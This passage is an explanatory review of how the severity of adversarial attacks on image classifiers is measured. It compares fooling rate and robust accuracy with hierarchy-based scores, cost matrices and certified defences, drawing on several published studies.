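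The two kinds of similarity agree only weakly. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, calculated similarities from the final-layer weights of 42 ImageNet networks and compared them with WordNet, using path length instead of the Wu-Palmer score. The rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.38, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. For "ski", the nearest classes in WordNet are "lighter", "pick" and "remote control", while those in the networks include "snowmobile" and "alp". The networks learn from photographs, in which skis and mountains often appear together.

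In a similar example from the 2020 paper, GoogLeNet confuses a yurt, a round tent, with an alp. Mopuri and colleagues point to the shared sky and landscape as well as the similar outline. The flip counts as mild under QI-Vis because the network's similarity for the pair is 0.137, just above the threshold.

### The dog test

Mopuri and colleagues tested how often attacks merely change the label from one dog breed to another. They attacked GoogLeNet on 800 validation images from 117 dog classes and counted the dogs it then labelled as a different breed. A wrong label picked at random would be another of these breeds about 12% of the time (116 in 999). The group reports that attacks computed for each image caused far more breed confusion than the breeds' small share of the labels would suggest. Image-agnostic attacks also caused the network to mistake one breed for another, even though these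 attacks tend to produce certain dominant labels.

So the image-specific attacks mostly make networks mistake dogs for other kinds of dog, which fits the 352 out of 390 that Shamsabadi and colleagues counted for DeepFool. But a test with only dog pictures can't support the paper's broader claim that strong attacks such as PGD have high fooling rates because of such mix-ups, since it leaves out the other 88% of classes. Dogs are also the most favourable case for the claim, because no other kind of object in ImageNet has so many near-duplicate classes.

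### Unequal budgets

The comparison between attacks has a further weakness, since DeepFool and CW did not use the same budget as the other five attacks. DeepFool stops once the label flips, which partly explains its low severity. The results apply to DeepFool as published and don't show how much damage it could do if it continued to the same limit as PGD.

CW's poor result also depends on its settings. In a supplement, Mopuri and colleagues report that CW scored higher on all three measures when they raised its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the picture. Above a rate of 0.1, the pictures became badly distorted. The main comparison used the default settings, so the 0.02 in the table isn't a limit on the method. Mopuri and colleagues also warned that the attack's performance can vary strongly with the size of the perturbation.

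Unequal budgets can't explain everything, however. In the 2019 experiments all the attacks had equal budgets, yet PGD-CW still left the old label much higher in the ranking than PGD-ML did. The difference came from the objective, because PGD-CW succeeds once a single other class overtakes the old label, and its objective doesn't reward raising a third or fourth class as well. The 2020 severity ranking therefore partly reflects what each attack was designed to do.

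All four networks in the 2020 paper had ordinary training, so its results don't show whether defences prevent severe errors. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of CLIP trained with three earlier methods to resist attacks on specific classes such as "horse" and "zebra". These models did poorly when the attacks targeted the parent class, "equine", instead. Training against any change of label may therefore give less protection against the larger errors that concerned Mopuri and colleagues.

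### Where adversarial images land

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, an independent group, tested the broader claim about mild flips in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). They used seven networks, including two vision transformers, a newer design than any in the 2020 paper. They studied transfer, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. Starting from 19,025 pictures that all seven networks classified correctly, they collected 289,244 cases in which a transferred image fooled a network. In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was already among that network's top five for the clean picture.

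They also used the WordNet hierarchy to check how often the wrong label stayed in the same family. About 85% of canine pictures stayed canine and 71% of bird pictures stayed birds, although birds make up only 59 of the 1,000 classes. This test gives better evidence that many flips are mild than the dog test does, because it covers all of ImageNet. Canines made up 18% of the successful cases, but leaving them out would lower the 71% figure only to about 70%.

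A wrong label from the network's top five isn't always close in meaning to the original, though. ImageNet has 125 classes of device, nearly as many as its 130 canine classes. When the original picture showed a device, the wrong label came from the top five 69% of the time but was another device only 34% of the time. For manufactured objects, the network's next-best guesses often belong to a different part of the hierarchy. Any estimate of how many flips are harmless will depend heavily on which pictures are in the test and on whether similarity is judged by the network's ranking or by the hierarchy.

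PGD and CW were far apart in the 2020 table but behaved almost identically in the 2021 results, where the wrong label came from the top five in 71.5% of cases for PGD and 70.5% for CW. The measures and the set-up both differed. FR@K measures how far the old label falls in the ranking, while the top-five figure shows where the new label came from. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed PGD a large budget of 38 steps, configured CW to produce more confident errors, and ran each attack only until it succeeded, whereas the 2020 PGD kept going after the label had changed. Stopping early probably favours nearby labels, so how severe an attack looks can depend as much on when the tester stops it as on which attack it is.

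In 2025, Filus and Cruz-Duarte partially replicated the work on newer networks, reporting fooling rate alongside a severity score for EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. The score, which is related to QI-Vis, uses the network's own weights to rank all classes by similarity to the true one, then measures how far down that list the post-attack label lies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran only targeted attacks and averaged the results over five methods, so their severity figures can't confirm or overturn the 2020 ranking of attacks, but they do support the case against relying on fooling rate alone. When the target was the class CLIP ranked as most similar to the true one, the average fooling rate was 83% and the average severity was 0.13. With the least similar class as the target, the fooling rate was slightly lower, at 77%, but the severity rose to 0.31.

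## The case for counting every flip, and for attacks that aim at severe errors

The simplest defence of fooling rate and robust accuracy is that a classifier should give the same answer to two pictures that look the same to a person. If an invisible change to a picture changes the label from terrier to hound, the network's answer depends on something other than what the picture shows, and nobody has good reason to expect the next error to be as mild. Mopuri and colleagues accept that from this perspective "all label flippings should be treated equally".

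### Why one number has its uses

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, define robust accuracy in a stricter form than the formula used for a single attack:

RA = share of images x for which label(x + δ) = true label of x, for every perturbation δ within the budget.

They stress that this measures stability rather than correctness. An attack can only give an upper bound on stability, since it may miss some harmful perturbations.

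If no perturbation within the budget changes the label, then none causes a severe error, however one defines severity. Robust accuracy under the strict definition is therefore a guaranteed minimum for every severity-based score of the same kind. A hospital and a car maker can both rely on it even if they disagree about which errors matter.

A single number with few settings is also easier to check, which matters in this field. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that other researchers quickly show most papers proposing defences to be incorrect, and they blame much of this on the difficulty of security evaluations. Every severity score adds a choice of hierarchy, threshold or cost, which gives researchers another way to get the evaluation wrong or to pick the version that favours their own method. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended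 classifiers, avoids those choices. Muthukumar and colleagues report that, as of February 2025, it ranked models by robust accuracy under budgets such as the max norm.

Apart from the weaknesses of WordNet distance, it is also hard to decide how much worse one error is than another. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) of the RAND Corporation ask whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm. They leave the question open and use mostly arbitrary values in their experiments.

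The argument for counting every flip assumes a budget too small to change the right answer. Muthukumar and colleagues show a large perturbation that turns a picture of a rose hip into a picture of something else, so a network that kept its old label would be wrong. They conclude that perfect robust accuracy may be neither achievable nor desirable under such budgets. The guaranteed minimum is also low in practice. The best of six RobustBench classifiers they tested on ImageNet had 25% robust accuracy with a budget of 16/255. For the other 75% of images, the score doesn't measure how bad the errors could be.

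### Attacks that accept any wrong label

A third position is that severity matters but should not be measured in the usual way. An untargeted attack either stops searching once it finds any error or never searches for worse errors at all. Scoring its results by severity therefore measures only how bad those errors happened to be, and an attacker may be able to cause much worse ones.

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, grouped into 20 coarse classes of five. Coarse accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label belongs to the right coarse class, so mistaking a pine for an oak does not lower it, but mistaking a fish for a truck does.

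They first ran ordinary untargeted PGD. Of the images that a standard network misclassified under attack, 36.8% still got a label from the right coarse class, compared with 33.7% of the clean images it misclassified. The attack caused many more errors but did not make them more severe.

Ma and colleagues then built an attack that counts only severe errors as successes. For each picture, it runs targeted PGD attacks toward the 95 labels outside the true coarse class, one label at a time, until the network outputs the target label. It fails only if none of the 95 attempts works. This takes so much computing that they used 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures, whereas they ran the untargeted attack on the full test set.

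The table compares four networks of the same design, all attacked with 50 steps and a budget of 8 out of 255. Adversarial training means training on pictures perturbed by PGD. The "cross-class" version uses perturbations aimed at a random label from another coarse class. The TRADES defence penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed pictures.

| Training | Robust accuracy, untargeted | Coarse accuracy, untargeted | Coarse accuracy, aimed at other coarse classes |
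|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01% | 24.84% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 21.05% | 37.16% | 24.60% |
| Adversarial, cross-class | 16.94% | 41.07% | 21.70% |
| TRADES | 26.48% | 41.22% | 29.80% |

An attacker can cause a severe error in the standard network on every picture tested, although judging by the middle column, the network seems to avoid severe errors on a quarter of them. Cross-class training scores better than the other kind of adversarial training under the untargeted attack (41.07% against 37.16%) but worse under the attack that aims at severe errors (21.70% against 24.60%).

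The collapse of the standard network is beyond doubt, but the change of order is less secure. A gap of 2.9 points on 1,000 pictures is 29 pictures. If the two networks had faced separate random samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. They probably faced the same pictures, which would make the comparison more reliable. With a budget of 4, the targeted attack left the two networks at 43.3% and 43.5%, a difference of two pictures in favour of cross-class training. (The untargeted results can't help here, because the paper prints almost exactly the same figures for budgets of 4 and 8, apparently by mistake.)

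Ma and colleagues observe that for ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, the gain in plain robust accuracy carries over to robustness against severe errors. Plain robust accuracy also ranks all four networks in the same order as the attack aimed at severe errors. Both findings support counting every flip. The misleading column applies a severity score to an untargeted attack, which is how Mopuri and colleagues used their measures for most of the attacks they compared. Four networks are too few to show that robust accuracy will always give the right order, but they do show that a severity score can be a worse guide to severe errors than a count of all errors if the attack isn't aimed at severe ones.

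Of the seven attacks in the 2020 paper, only I-FGSM-LL aims for a distant label. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that the same kind of attack moved more than 97% of pictures to another of their 11 groups, compared with 35.8% for DeepFool on ResNet50. They also found that group changes transfer less well than label changes when an attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another. So an attacker without access to the target network would find severe errors harder to cause.

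Even a targeted attack can be too weak to reveal the worst case. Ma and colleagues proposed a network that combines one classifier for the coarse classes with 20 for the fine ones. Without adversarial training, it kept 3.3% coarse accuracy under their main attack, but 0% when they attacked its coarse classifier directly. With adversarial training, it kept 24.4% under the strongest version of the main attack, compared with 24.0% for a single network. With TRADES, the figures were 28.9% and 28.8%. These gaps amount to four pictures and one picture out of 1,000, though Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant.

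### Worse errors, but fewer of them

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, measured severity on a finer scale using iNaturalist-H, a version of iNaturalist-19 with 1,010 species arranged in a biological family tree. As in the ImageNet organisers' old score, the size of a mistake is the height in the tree of the smallest group that contains both species. Confusing two species of one genus counts as 1, and confusing a plant with an animal counts as 7.

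Jeanneret and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD to attack a network with adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 29.64% to 11.07%, but the average severity of its mistakes was 3.25 both before and after the attack. About four-fifths of the mistakes in the second average are on pictures that the network already got wrong and that the researchers left unperturbed. Since those mistakes average 3.25 and so does the total, the new ones must average about 3.25 as well. PGD's errors were therefore about as severe as the network's ordinary ones, as they were on CIFAR-100.

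This result could be read as a reason to ignore severity, since measuring it adds nothing if it never changes. But Jeanneret and colleagues changed it by changing the attack's objective. One of their attacks considers only species close to the true one, and another considers only distant species. A third adds up the evidence for every species in a larger group, such as an order, and pushes the picture out of the whole group. (In practice it uses the highest score in each group as an approximation.)

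The third attack caused the most severe errors. When it flipped a picture's label, the mistake was on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels larger than with PGD, depending on the level of the tree it attacked, but it flipped fewer labels than PGD. The attack restricted to distant species showed the same trade-off, while the one restricted to close species caused milder but more frequent errors. In two settings, the close-species attack lowered accuracy by 0.05 and 0.09 points more than PGD did.

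An attacker must therefore choose between causing more errors and causing more severe ones, and a single score doesn't show this trade-off. A defender may not face it. Jeanneret and colleagues trained a second network on the large groups first and then on smaller and smaller ones. Under PGD, its accuracy was 12.15% instead of 11.07%, and the average severity of its mistakes was 3.01 instead of 3.25. It was also more accurate on clean pictures.

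### Putting a price on each error

A cost matrix lists a cost for each pair of true and predicted class, so an error and its reverse can have different costs. Take a network that classifies tumours:

| | Tumour is malignant | Tumour is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts malignant | 0 | 1 |
| Network predicts benign | 10 | 0 |

Let p be the network's estimate of the probability that the tumour is malignant. Predicting "benign" has an expected cost of 10 × p, and predicting "malignant" has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). The second is cheaper when

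p > 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09.

An ordinary classifier predicts "malignant" only when its estimated probability of malignancy, p, is above 0.5. Suppose a malignant tumour has p = 0.6. An attacker needs to push p just below 0.5 to fool the ordinary classifier, but below 0.09 to fool the cost-sensitive one. The lower threshold also makes false alarms easier to cause, because a benign tumour with p = 0.05 needs only a small push to rise above 0.09. These extra false alarms could raise the fooling rate even as the total harm falls.

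Zhang and Evans (2018) brought cost matrices to the defence of neural networks in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*. They argue that training against every possible error uses up much of a network's capacity on errors that hardly matter. Their method builds on a technique that can certify a picture, meaning that it proves mathematically that no perturbation within the budget will cause a given error. They score a network by its cost-sensitive robust error:

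cost-sensitive robust error = 1 − (pictures certified against every costly error) / (pictures from classes where a costly error is possible).

A score based on a certificate, unlike one based on an attack, doesn't depend on how hard the tester tried. If the certificate is too conservative, the network looks less safe than it is, which is better than looking safer than it is.

With a network trained against all errors, 10.08% of handwritten fours were not certified against being read as nines. Training against that error alone reduced the share to 1.02%. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans counted only misclassifications of animals as vehicles. This reduced the uncertified share from 16.67% to 7.42% and the error rate on clean pictures from 31.80% to 26.65%.

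Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, modelled on the aims of a cheque forger. Misreading a digit as a larger one cost the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 2 cost 1 and turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64. Training with these costs reduced the average certified cost from 2.245 to 0.947. This ranking of errors comes from what a forger stands to gain, so no measure of distance between the digits' meanings would have produced it. The experiments used small networks and simple pictures, and Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method could not yet handle realistic ones.

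The next year, Hartnett and colleagues applied error penalties to full-size ImageNet networks, attacking the networks rather than certifying them. They randomly assigned 100 classes to a "sensitive" group and 900 to an "insensitive" one. Labelling a sensitive class as insensitive carried a penalty of 200, and every other error carried a penalty between 1 and 5. They then attacked an adversarially trained network on 50,000 pictures, using ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16.

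| Attack | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 |
| Aimed at random classes | 57.0% | 8.44 |
| Aimed at the costliest classes | 56.9% | 8.45 |
| Raises the lowest expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 |

The last attack tries to make every answer available to the network have a high expected cost. It fooled the network on fewer pictures than the other two but raised the average cost much more. Ranking the three by accuracy would therefore put the most harmful attack last. Like the results of Jeanneret and colleagues, this shows that attackers can give up some errors to make the rest more severe, though the sizes of the costs here were arbitrary.

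Aiming at costly classes did better than aiming at random ones only when the attack took more steps, so a weak search can understate the danger even when it targets the right classes. The network's decision rule made a larger difference than the choice of attack. When Hartnett and colleagues had the network choose the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one, the average cost under the last attack dropped from 13.94 to 3.50, but accuracy on clean pictures also dropped, from 68.3% to 61.2%.

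By 2025, researchers could certify larger networks against severe errors. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify many copies of a picture with random noise added and take the most common answer. The wider the gap between that answer and the others, the larger the perturbation that provably cannot change the result. If only severe errors count, the provably safe perturbation is usually larger, because the second most common answer may be a harmless mistake.

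Xin and colleagues tested eight training methods on photographs of skin lesions, counting a missed malignant lesion as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy was similar for all eight, between 80.5% and 83.2%, but certified cost-sensitive robustness ranged from 0.79% to 34.4%. Much of that range has little to do with attacks. The networks recognised between 0.8% and 41.3% of malignant lesions without any attack, and no method can certify a picture that the network already gets wrong. Most lesions in the data are benign, so a network can reach 83% accuracy while missing almost every malignant one. The comparison is strong evidence against relying on ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't test robust accuracy, which they do not report for these networks.

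### Putting severity into the budget

Muthukumar and colleagues keep robust accuracy as the score and change which perturbations count as small. Their measure, projected displacement, starts from training pictures of other classes. The direction from the original picture x to one of those pictures is "unsafe", because moving far enough along it changes what the picture shows. The threat of a perturbation δ is

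threat(x, δ) = max over u of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u),

where u is an unsafe direction, δ · u is how far the perturbation moves the picture along it, and g is half the distance to the training picture at the other end. A perturbation that covers a quarter of that distance has a threat of 0.5 in that direction. Blur or noise can change many pixel values a great deal and still have a low threat, because it doesn't make the picture more like another class.

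A second version multiplies g by the WordNet distance between the two classes, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the distance between two breeds of hound is 0.2. Moving a foxhound towards a wolfhound then uses up the budget five times as fast, so the attacker can move it only a fifth as far. Moving it towards a fire truck uses up the budget at nearly the old rate. The test therefore excludes many perturbations that would cause mild errors.

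In practice, the weighting changed the robust accuracy of the six RobustBench classifiers by at most one percentage point. Muthukumar and colleagues call this surprising and interpret it as a sign that the models cannot tell distant classes apart. Another possible explanation is that their search for perturbations did not use the weighting. They ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that counts any wrong label as success, under the usual pixel limit, and only afterwards shrank the perturbations to fit the new limit.

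The weighted rule allows only a subset of the perturbations that the unweighted rule allows, so robust accuracy should never be lower under the weighted rule. Yet it is one point lower for three of the six classifiers. The test was therefore too imprecise to show whether weighting by WordNet matters. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for the new limit would often give more accurate and more pessimistic results.

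### Was the 2020 paper first?

Earlier work had evaluated with metrics other than fooling rate, although Mopuri and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of none. Zhang and Evans had scored defences by cost-sensitive robust error in 2018, and Hartnett and colleagues had compared attacks on ImageNet by average cost in 2019. Zhang and Evans also cite older research outside deep learning, including work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 on spam filters facing an adversary with unequal costs. Mopuri and colleagues contradict their own claim in their section on FR@K, where they credit the lab's 2019 paper with a similar metric.

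A narrower claim holds up against the 2018 and 2019 papers on costs, because neither scored errors by how close two classes are in meaning or appearance, and neither compared a wide range of standard attacks on ordinary networks. Hartnett and colleagues even shuffled the ImageNet labels to keep similar classes from being grouped together.

A year later, in 2021, Ma and colleagues made the same kind of claim, writing that all prior work on adversarial examples for neural networks had treated every misclassification equally. Their reference list includes neither the papers on costs nor the one by Mopuri and colleagues.
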